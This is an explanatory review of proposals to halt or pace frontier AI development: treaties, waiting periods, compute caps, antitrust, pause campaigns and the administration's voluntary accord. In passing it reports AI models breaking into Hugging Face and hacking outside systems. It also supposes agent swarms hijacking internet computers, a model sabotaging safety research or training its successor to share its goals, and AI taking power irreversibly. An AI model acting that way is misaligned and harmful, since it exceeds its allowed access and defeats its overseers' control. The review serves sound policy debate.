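Their two main worries are countries that don't join and secret state projects in countries that do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. A ban on superintelligence would have to do better, because in their view a single failure could be as bad as a nuclear war. Even if nobody cheated, a leader who believed that a rival was secretly building superintelligence might decide it was safer to abandon the agreement and build it first.

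A government could also break the agreement openly and start a large training run almost immediately, because the draft lets existing chips keep running so that people can still use today's AI. Destroying the chips would give other countries years of warning, since the offender would have to rebuild its industry first. Scher and his colleagues considered this and decided that the extra safety was not clearly worth losing the benefits of the chips.

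Technical progress could also make the rules ineffective. All the thresholds are based on the assumption that frontier AI needs enormous amounts of specialised computing power. A different approach might need far less, and a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on it without attracting attention.

One of the draft's assumptions already looks out of date. Scher and his colleagues chose to restrict training but mostly not the use of existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to AI research. If Amodei is right that AI began to speed up that research in the summer of 2026, people could use existing models to look for the shortcuts that the research ban is meant to prevent. Governments would then have to monitor how data centres run AI as well as how they train it, which Scher and his colleagues expected to be more intrusive.

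### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project also wants a deal between the United States and China, but would begin with a pause. Eli Lifland (December 2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators should then try very hard to get an international slowdown, he argues.

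Lifland would accept either MIRI's draft agreement, which he calls Plan S, or Plan A, the subject of the project's second scenario. In Plan A, the two governments ban runaway self-improvement by AI and check each other's compliance, but they do not stop all progress. Companies in several countries would be "scaling slowly and safely" (plan quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but it would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted (AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*).

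If the talks fail and China's leaders seem determined to race no matter what anyone offers, Lifland would move to Plan B. The United States would resume development only as fast as it must to avoid losing to China, and would look for ways to slow China down.

Lifland rejects a purely domestic slowdown because he thinks it would end too early. In his view, nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI helping on the research. Making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it estimates that the next developer would probably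 catch up in a couple of years.

Avi Parrack (2026) agrees, in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, that the United States is only a few months ahead in research but argues that its advantage in computing power, about nine to one, is equivalent to years. Parrack concludes that the country can slow down without losing its lead. This answers people who fear losing to China, but not Lifland's objection, because a country can keep its economic and military advantage while a rival reaches the dangerous level of AI.

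The six-month estimate is also a problem for Lifland's own sequence. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START nuclear treaty in 1991. If talks on AI took even a quarter of that time, the American lead would be gone long before they ended, unless China had paused as well. As its lead shrank, Washington would have to decide whether Chinese negotiators were stalling or being careful.

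In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a similar idea for companies, in which one company pauses, then resumes if the others do not follow. He acknowledges that such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. Governments deal with such evidence more often, but they also misread each other.

Plan B may be useful even if nobody carries it out. Chinese leaders need a reason to sign, because if they thought the pause would last whether or not they signed, they could wait and catch up. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept permanent second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. But such a threat could undo some of the goodwill the pause was meant to create.

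### What the theory takes for granted

An international halt would require leaders in both Washington and Beijing to become frightened of superintelligence. MIRI thinks a crisis or near miss could bring this about, but so could a surge of public support for regulation or a better understanding of the danger among policymakers. When people say the political will is missing, MIRI replies that policies often lack it until it suddenly appears. That is fair, but many policies never gain support at all.

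The larger assumption is that leaders who understood the danger would choose to stop. Scher and his colleagues believe they would, and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough. Amodei is a counterexample. By their own account, he puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. Yet in the essay that Lifland was answering, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get there first. He runs an AI company, so his incentives differ from a president's, but a president who had been briefed on the risk of extinction could easily reason the same way.

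The three organisations treat the US-China deal differently. MIRI's draft assumes it, since the agreement cannot start without both countries. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, and keeps Plan B in case China refuses. ControlAI puts the deal after a series of national laws, each of which is supposed to make the next more likely. That effect is also an assumption, because a British ban would set an example but would not stop a data centre in Texas or Shenzhen.

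Scher and his colleagues expect nearly every other country to follow once the two powers have agreed, out of fear of superintelligence or under pressure from sanctions. But they wrote in 2025 that neither power was worried enough to agree to a halt, and in the July 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* they still wrote that the political will did not exist. Two months later, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between the American and Chinese presidents.

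## The case for pacing: companies and governments slow development together

Some people who build frontier AI oppose a halt but want the world to be able to slow them down. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and more signed later. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", that is, to control how fast AI builds better AI.

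The signatories asked for an option to slow development later, if the technology outruns the people building it, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their letter contains no speed limit or test for when to apply one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the companies to start designing pacing mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

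The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. So many senior people probably signed because the request was so modest. Drake Thomas of Anthropic signed while estimating a roughly 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, signed while expecting things to go "extraordinarily well" with even moderate prudence. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both.

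### Why slow down without stopping

Many supporters of pacing worry about a speed of progress that AI has not reached yet. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects that once AI runs the whole research process, models will improve as much in 24 hours as they recently did in three to six months. Ball wants a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". So Ball and a PauseAI volunteer can both call for slower AI, even though Ball would let progress speed up from today's rate and the volunteer would stop it.

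Amodei goes further than Ball and wants companies to improve their models more slowly than they do now. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face breach, but more capable, could take over the entire internet by hijacking its computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a stop both infeasible and undesirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. These are mostly reasons why a stop would be undesirable. Only the first has much to do with feasibility, and it would lose most of its force if the authoritarian states stopped too.

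Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, opposes a pause for a different reason. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI development and then have to resume from a worse position. Pacing, as he describes it, lets a government speed up AI development when security is good and slow it down when institutions cannot keep up. He thinks pacing could even suit people who want rapid progress, because a frightened government might otherwise take control of the industry.

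Before he became interested in pacing, Amodei already had a theory of change, which he calls the "race to the top". In this theory, a company that builds AI carefully and does well commercially can lead its rivals to adopt the same practices. Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can copy. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this.

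He admits that the theory works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is the main flaw, because Anthropic's success draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, rivals could match Anthropic on every practice and still build something that nobody can control. He also suspects that some recruits say a safety practice attracted them because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what attracts people.

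### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The case for pacing now rather than later depends on whether AI has started to speed up its own development. Hammond thinks a weak form of this has begun, because AI already does part of the companies' software engineering. According to the July letter, the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. These are beliefs, though, and AI companies benefit when investors share them.

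In November, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The finding covers only one company.

AI may also be getting better at the less routine parts of research. The blog Noahpinion describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar five to seven days. But the comparison involved only two researchers and one problem, and progress on that problem could be measured with a score, which isn't true of much research.

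The term "recursive self-improvement" covers very different things, so how far it has gone is hard to say. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other, an AI would build its successor, which would build the next one, without human involvement. He says AI cannot yet do this but might be able to soon.

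Even forecasters who work together disagree about the timing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August, reports that staff members' median dates for a nearer milestone, the full automation of software engineering, range from 2027 to 2030. The evidence supports a real acceleration, at least at Anthropic, but one well short of the runaway process Hammond describes. Leicht thinks even this weaker acceleration could justify pacing, because institutions may be too slow to respond.

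### From a plan to a draft law

The September plan began with what companies would do themselves. Evaluators from groups such as METR would work inside the companies, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how they were trained. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The later steps were coordination among democracies and then with authoritarian states. These could overlap with the first step, and he expected some steps to be much harder than others.

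Rival leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, welcomed the plan, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft to the supporters, and says that Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. Hassabis had already backed the ability to slow down, according to a Google researcher's comment on the July letter.

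Pacing has wide support, but each company is free to decide what it means. In August, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI was consciously slowing its development but had no interest in an extended pause, and that Altman still meant to release the company's next model soon.

By November Amodei wanted legislation. His five principles would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
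- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before it used a much stronger new model to improve later ones.
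- **Pacing the frontier.** A company could not train or deploy a model above certain levels of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. Lifland supports the first three principles too, and accepts that the government will have to make disputed judgements about what to block, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

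Anthropic has begun to follow some of the principles voluntarily. It started working with embedded evaluators in the autumn, and a White House accord has since recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable, although safety and security teams may use it during that time. It has also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until January at the earliest. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

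According to Parekh, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, and has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. The Straits Times reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems during the delay.

Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. This gap is consistent with his argument for legislation, since a company that expects its rivals to ignore a rule has reason to adopt a weak version of it. It also shows how little one company will do alone, even when its chief executive believes in the policy.

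### Three kinds of limit

Leicht complains that people use "pacing" for several different policies, so opponents attack proposals that supporters do not make, and supporters claim benefits their proposals would not bring. He distinguishes input limits, which reduce the resources that go into AI development, safety gates, which a company must pass before it continues, and speed limits, which allow only a set amount of progress at a time. He would combine all three in sequence. Amodei calls his waiting period a speed limit, but it restricts only how soon a company may use its next model for research, not how much better that model can be.

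Leicht also separates pacing from safety legislation in general. Someone could want strict safety standards for companies without caring how fast they progress, or oppose such standards but still want slower progress so that society has time to adapt. He expects that if nobody works out the details of pacing in advance, frightened politicians will do something blunter, such as shutting down one or two laboratories.

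*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how a legal waiting period might work. During training, a company would regularly save a version of the model and send an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for instance to fight a model that was already causing damage.

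The company could continue training while it waited. The post rejects a ban on further training because companies would respond by saving fewer versions for testing, and because they would keep finding better methods during the ban and could then apply them all at once.

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a longer wait, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would keep the newest models away from that research for longer, since a dangerous model might sabotage it or train its successor to share its goals. The public would also probably get to use each model before the company used it to build the next one. But auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

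A **compute cap** limits the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies log every job that runs on their chips, classify each one by whether it contributes to capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In the paper's example, the share of a company's computing power spent on capabilities research falls from 64% to about 20%, while the share spent on serving customers rises from 19% to about 51%. The company loses less than it would by leaving the chips idle, because it can sell most of the computing power it takes from research.

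The AI Futures Project's August version would have reserved at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. Raising the customers' share to 100% would pause frontier training, which the group offered as a stopgap while the government prepared something better.

Companies would try to get around such a rule. One could sell access to its model to an outside firm, which would use the model to produce training data and sell that data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers do with their models. Companies could also describe capabilities research as safety research, since much real work is both. The group would make them publish the code and results of their safety work, so a company that cheated would give its competitors discoveries it had paid for. But companies might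 then keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them.

A waiting period also needs audits of computing power. Without them, a company could break the rule using chips that nobody was monitoring (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*).

**Limits tied to safety evidence** would make a company's permitted speed depend on how dangerous its work is. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. In an example from the AI Futures Project, full-speed development carries a 75% chance that AI takes power irreversibly, and regulation cuts this to about 40% without letting China overtake. With three companies, that allows each a risk of roughly 1% a month, which would reach a combined 40% after about 17 months.

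The group admits that this limit is extremely high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But unlike a cap on computing power, a limit based on risk would reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a model that misbehaved.

In August the AI Futures Project considered this the ideal system if governments could run it competently, and it was also the option that interested Mowshowitz most. It depends on assessors being right about risks that nobody knows how to measure well, and on their resisting pressure from companies. A government could also use a disputed risk estimate to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a cap that applies equally to everyone. Lifland now disagrees with Amodei about the fifth principle, a limit based on assessed risk, and would rather cap computing power.

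### How much time the limits would buy

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much several of these measures would delay later milestones. The last row is a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean, and the others are Lifland's.

| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI does all AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
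| 14-day wait | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement ("intelligence explosion") | About a year |

Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in small steps. The estimate for the 14-day wait depends on the wait staying in force throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, but Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. All the figures for the waits are the middle of a wide range of outcomes, and Lifland describes the uncertainty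 as high.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately ran the same model for a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Their run is a useful check on the calculation, but any mistake in the model would affect both sets of results.

The delays are short because researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models would reach some critical level. If all research stopped for 14 days for each generation, the waits would add up to 84 days, more than twice the delay Gould and Bostock found. Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, finds even the offer of 14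 days so inadequate that it almost leaves him speechless.

The six-week training delay has even less effect, for a similar reason. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so the training run may start late but produce a better model. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Both may be right, since six weeks can erase a good part of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI.

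The waits are all much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland still supports them, partly because companies would learn how to follow such a rule, but he recommends a longer wait. Waits have more effect if AI is greatly speeding up research, so people who doubt that it is have less reason to object.

The 15% cap comes closer. Larsen and Dean estimate a delay of about a year if it starts in January 2027, though they have little confidence in any single detail of their proposal. They think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use that year to negotiate something more durable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) rate caps as about as good as long waits, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows progress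 immediately and a wait has more lasting benefits.

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about what a slowdown in one country can achieve. Lifland does not believe that the United States could make the risk very small with little help from other countries. He reads Amodei as believing it could, though Amodei never quite says so.

### The antitrust obstacle

If all the leading companies wanted to slow down, they could sign an agreement to do so, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint promise to delay new models looks a lot like that. The law is based on the idea that customers lose when rivals stop competing, and it has no obvious exception for rivals who stop because they are worried about safety.

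Hammond proposes using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government approve agreements between companies and protect those companies from antitrust claims. AI companies would form a consortium with narrow antitrust exemptions. It would share safety and security practices, pay for independent evaluations and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays. This might be quicker than passing a new law, but it would need an administration that wanted AI companies to slow down.

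Critics suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Whatever its purpose, an agreement to slow down would also protect the leading companies from being overtaken. Karpf accepts that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive proposed slowing development.

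Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such power over Anthropic. This was a fair criticism of the September plan. The November principles partly address it, because under them the government could block a model.

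Companies can also slow down one at a time, without an agreement. The AI Futures Project suggests that once every company trusts the same outside risk assessments, each could reduce its risk a little and see whether the others do the same. The group admits that this would be very fragile, because any frontier company could return to full speed and the rest would probably follow.

A limit set by law would bind all the companies without needing their agreement, so it would avoid the antitrust problem. Until Congress passes one, OpenAI or Google can adopt Anthropic's 14-day wait on its own, but the three companies would take an antitrust risk if they promised each other to keep it.

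## The case against campaigning for a pause

A person can want a pause and still think it unwise to campaign for one. The campaign might fail and make milder rules harder to pass, or it might win a law that leaves everyone in more danger. Leicht makes both arguments in *Press Play To Continue*, and he thinks even people whose main concern is catastrophe should oppose a pause. He wrote the essay in early 2026, the week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction.

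### Why Leicht does not want to start again

Leicht thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped. Limited computing power has kept progress gradual, and it means that only large organisations that governments can track can build frontier models. Several private companies share the lead, so they must compete for staff and customers, and no government or monopolist controls the technology. Liberal democracies also control most of the supply chain, which gives their legislatures some power over it.

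He doubts that these conditions would survive a stop, and he prefers them to whatever might replace them. Investors who lost money once might not come back, and governments that ignored AI in its early years now know what it can do.

A critic who favours a pause replied that its purpose is to buy time to improve the situation, which is nothing like drawing new cards. The critic also saw the current situation as less favourable, arguing that competition between companies drives the race and that control of the supply chain hardly matters if the race ends in extinction whoever wins.

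In the comments, Leicht conceded that he had not properly developed the idea of a reshuffle. He explained that the industry's finances depend on expected rapid growth and would probably not survive a pause. But people would still know that advanced AI was possible and would look for other ways to build it, perhaps ones that a pause movement would not notice. Governments might lead that second attempt, which might need fewer chips.

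How serious this is depends on the design of the pause. MIRI's draft agreement would let companies keep selling access to existing models, so some of the industry would survive. It would also restrict research into more efficient methods, which is the work Leicht expects people to turn to. That restriction is probably the hardest part of the draft to enforce.

### The pause that Congress would pass

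Leicht expects support for a pause to come from the edges of American politics. Sanders is on the left of the Senate, and Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator, expressed sympathy with the bill's concerns soon after it appeared. Other ideas that appealed to both men, such as a cap on credit-card interest, have made no progress, and a bill like this needs 60 votes in the Senate. Condemning the moratorium is also an easy way for moderates who want to regulate AI to show that they aren't hostile to technology. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it within hours.

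If a pause did pass, Leicht thinks it would be because people angry about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies had joined the campaign. They have bigger lobbies than people who worry about extinction, so they would settle the details. They could agree fairly quickly on a domestic moratorium, and politicians would want to pass one before the presidential primaries. A treaty would take much longer, and AI development could move to even a single country that refused to sign. Leicht therefore expects Congress to pass the moratorium and promise to work on a treaty later. He considers a moratorium without a treaty worse than nothing, because the industry would regroup abroad, where American voters couldn't influence it.

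Others had worried about a half-measure before him. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, guessed that some pauses would be bad. His example was a pause that rested on executive orders the next president would probably overturn, with patchy enforcement and no effect on progress in chips and algorithms. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* shares Sanders's concerns but warns that his moratorium might leave people even worse off.

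The text of the bill partly supports Leicht's argument. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge lists the conditions for ending the moratorium. Congress would have to require government review of AI products before release and legislate on job losses, electricity prices, local vetoes over data centres, subsidies and union labour. Only the review requirement has much to do with catastrophe. The bill's definition of an AI data centre also covers many sites that do ordinary cloud computing.

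But the bill also has an international part, a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without comparable protections, including protection from "existential risks". Readers debating the bill in Asterisk quoted a press release that presented it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Leicht knew about the export ban and thinks it would fail, because supply chains move over time and other countries already have chips.

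Leicht's critic expected the American security establishment to resist a unilateral pause, leading the president to either veto the bill or negotiate an international pause. Leicht thought this prediction was far too specific, because it required security officials to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years while diplomats negotiated, but not strong or determined enough to stop it. He also could not see how a movement would persuade 60 senators but not the president.

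The critic's argument about the movement was better. For Leicht's fear to come true, people worried about extinction would need enough influence to make a pause popular but too little to affect what the law says. The critic thought this was unlikely. They expected a pause to pass only once most people believed that AI would otherwise replace humanity. Voters who believed that would want an international pause.

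Leicht replied that an anti-AI movement will grow with or without safety campaigners. He worries that campaigners who join it will damage their own cause, because doing so takes much less influence than steering the rest of the movement.

Pull the Plug's December march, which did not call for a pause, fits Leicht's account of the coalition. However, his two predictions are in some tension. If a pause is as unlikely to pass as he says, there is little danger of a bad one, and campaigning does harm mainly by damaging other proposals.

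### Good policy, bad politics

An earlier objection concerned the words campaigners use. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, pointed out that the most effective opponents of housebuilding in England call themselves the Campaign to Protect Rural England, not Pause Housebuilding. In the 1940s they helped to shape a planning system that makes permission to build hard to get. Clare suggested a similar system for AI, in which companies would have to prove their models safe through independent audits, ethics reviews and public risk reports. If no company could prove this, development would stop for a while without anyone having demanded a halt.

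Commenters doubted the comparison because there is no international race to build housing, and builders are much less powerful than AI companies. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops had said openly what they were against. Opinion polls gave Clare modest support. In one survey from the time, 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25% opposed it, while 70% wanted AI regulated in something like the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

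Clare also thought that proof of safety was closer to what most worried people want, and Holly Elmore had used the same idea to argue for the word "pause". But Clare described the rules as "ostensibly" aiming to prevent harm. If companies believed that campaigners had designed the audits to be impossible to pass, they would have good reason to fight every later request for an audit.

The worry about lost credibility came later, with the Sanders bill. Purser fears that a moratorium led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing issue just when it needs support from both parties, though she thinks it could also push Republicans to take AI governance more seriously. Leicht is more pessimistic. He expects careful proposals to get caught up in the fight over a pause and then be judged by the standards of a presidential primary. A reader of Purser's article saw the bill as a way to build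 a coalition, because people worried about jobs or the environment might listen to warnings about AI risk from someone who took their concerns seriously.

Campaigners often say that a radical demand makes moderate ones look reasonable. Leicht does not think this works for a pause, because moderates in Congress rejected the whole idea instead of offering a gentler version. By September a gentler version existed outside Congress. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk had all said AI development needed to slow down, and Leicht has since written about how to make pacing work. On this evidence, pause campaigners cannot claim much credit, since the executives spoke up after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

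Another objection, from a participant in the 2023 debate, is that public pressure might lead AI companies to work on looking good rather than on whatever most reduces the risk. This participant wanted a pause, but one that would begin when tests showed a model had reached a dangerous level of ability.

Leicht would start with rules that he thinks can pass now: transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection. Governments would then build a closely supervised market for independent assessment and write narrow rules to fix whatever problems the assessors found. His critic asked what would happen if the assessors found that only a global halt would make the risk acceptable. Leicht's plan does not cover that case. He thinks nobody yet knows enough about the technology to decide on drastic action. But a treaty takes years to negotiate, so a government that waited for the assessors'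 verdict would start very late.

### The administration's case for voluntary commitments

The Trump administration objects to the policy itself. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the case in September after Amodei called for pacing. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier and could "agree not to build" superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he opposed giving them an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" or an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

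Sacks told Bloomberg the next day that making products safe is a company's basic duty, and that the companies seemed to be bargaining over it. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that a company that releases unsafe technology could face civil or even criminal cases. He also liked the idea of standards for transparency and auditing, as long as the auditors were truly independent.

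On this view, the companies can slow down today if they think they should, without waiting for Congress, let alone a treaty with China, and courts and customers will punish them if they are careless. Sacks thinks a government-run slowdown would mainly help two companies that already dominate the industry.

He also thinks the fear is exaggerated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). President Trump dismissed warnings about runaway AI in a series of posts and called the push for a slowdown politically motivated. The White House also does not want to lose its lead over China.

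On 29 September the administration turned this approach into an accord with six companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

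Sacks's advice does not solve the problem that led the companies to ask for help. Google, Meta and xAI are also at the frontier and signed the accord too. They could overtake Anthropic and OpenAI, and a pact among all five would carry the antitrust risk that Sacks refuses to remove.

Product liability also has limits. It makes a company pay after something has gone wrong, but no company could pay for a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, and nobody could sue after human extinction. It is also hard to apply to models that a company is still testing, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face. The European Union has chosen both regulation, through the AI Act, and liability. From 9 December it applies strict liability to software, which means a maker can be liable without having been careless.

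The case for self-policing had a bad start. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Campaigners also thought it was not enough. Two weeks later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

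The administration's suspicion of the companies' motives is harder to answer. People who want much stricter regulation, such as Hanley and Rao, share it.

### Reform and resilience instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they think that people who concentrate on slowing AI's capabilities have misjudged what determines its effects. The paper does not say that a pause would be dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change. If AI discovered new drugs much faster, for example, patients would still wait years for clinical trials. The three would then ask how to speed up the trials, perhaps by testing drugs in computer simulations.

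Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they counted as "normal" technologies even though both changed the world.

Kapoor and colleagues think that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. This assumption leads the executives to predict a century of progress in a few years, and the critics to see slowing AI as the main way to keep people safe. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on making each model safe or keeping it from people who would misuse it. They want institutions to reform, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

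In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. That supports the case for resilience, but it also suggests that resilience takes time to build. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example.

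As an objection to campaigning, this is mostly about where effort should go, and political attention is scarcer than money. A legislature that spends a session fighting over a moratorium has less time to reform drug trials or unemployment insurance. Money matters less because PauseAI's small budget would not do much for the security of power grids.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that AI may be very different from earlier technologies, which makes governance and work on alignment urgent. The Hugging Face breach shows one difference. The company had not adopted the models that broke into its systems, so slow adoption could not protect it. Better security might have, which counts in favour of resilience. But resilience is about withstanding damage and recovering from it, and people who want a pause are afraid of a loss of control that would be permanent.

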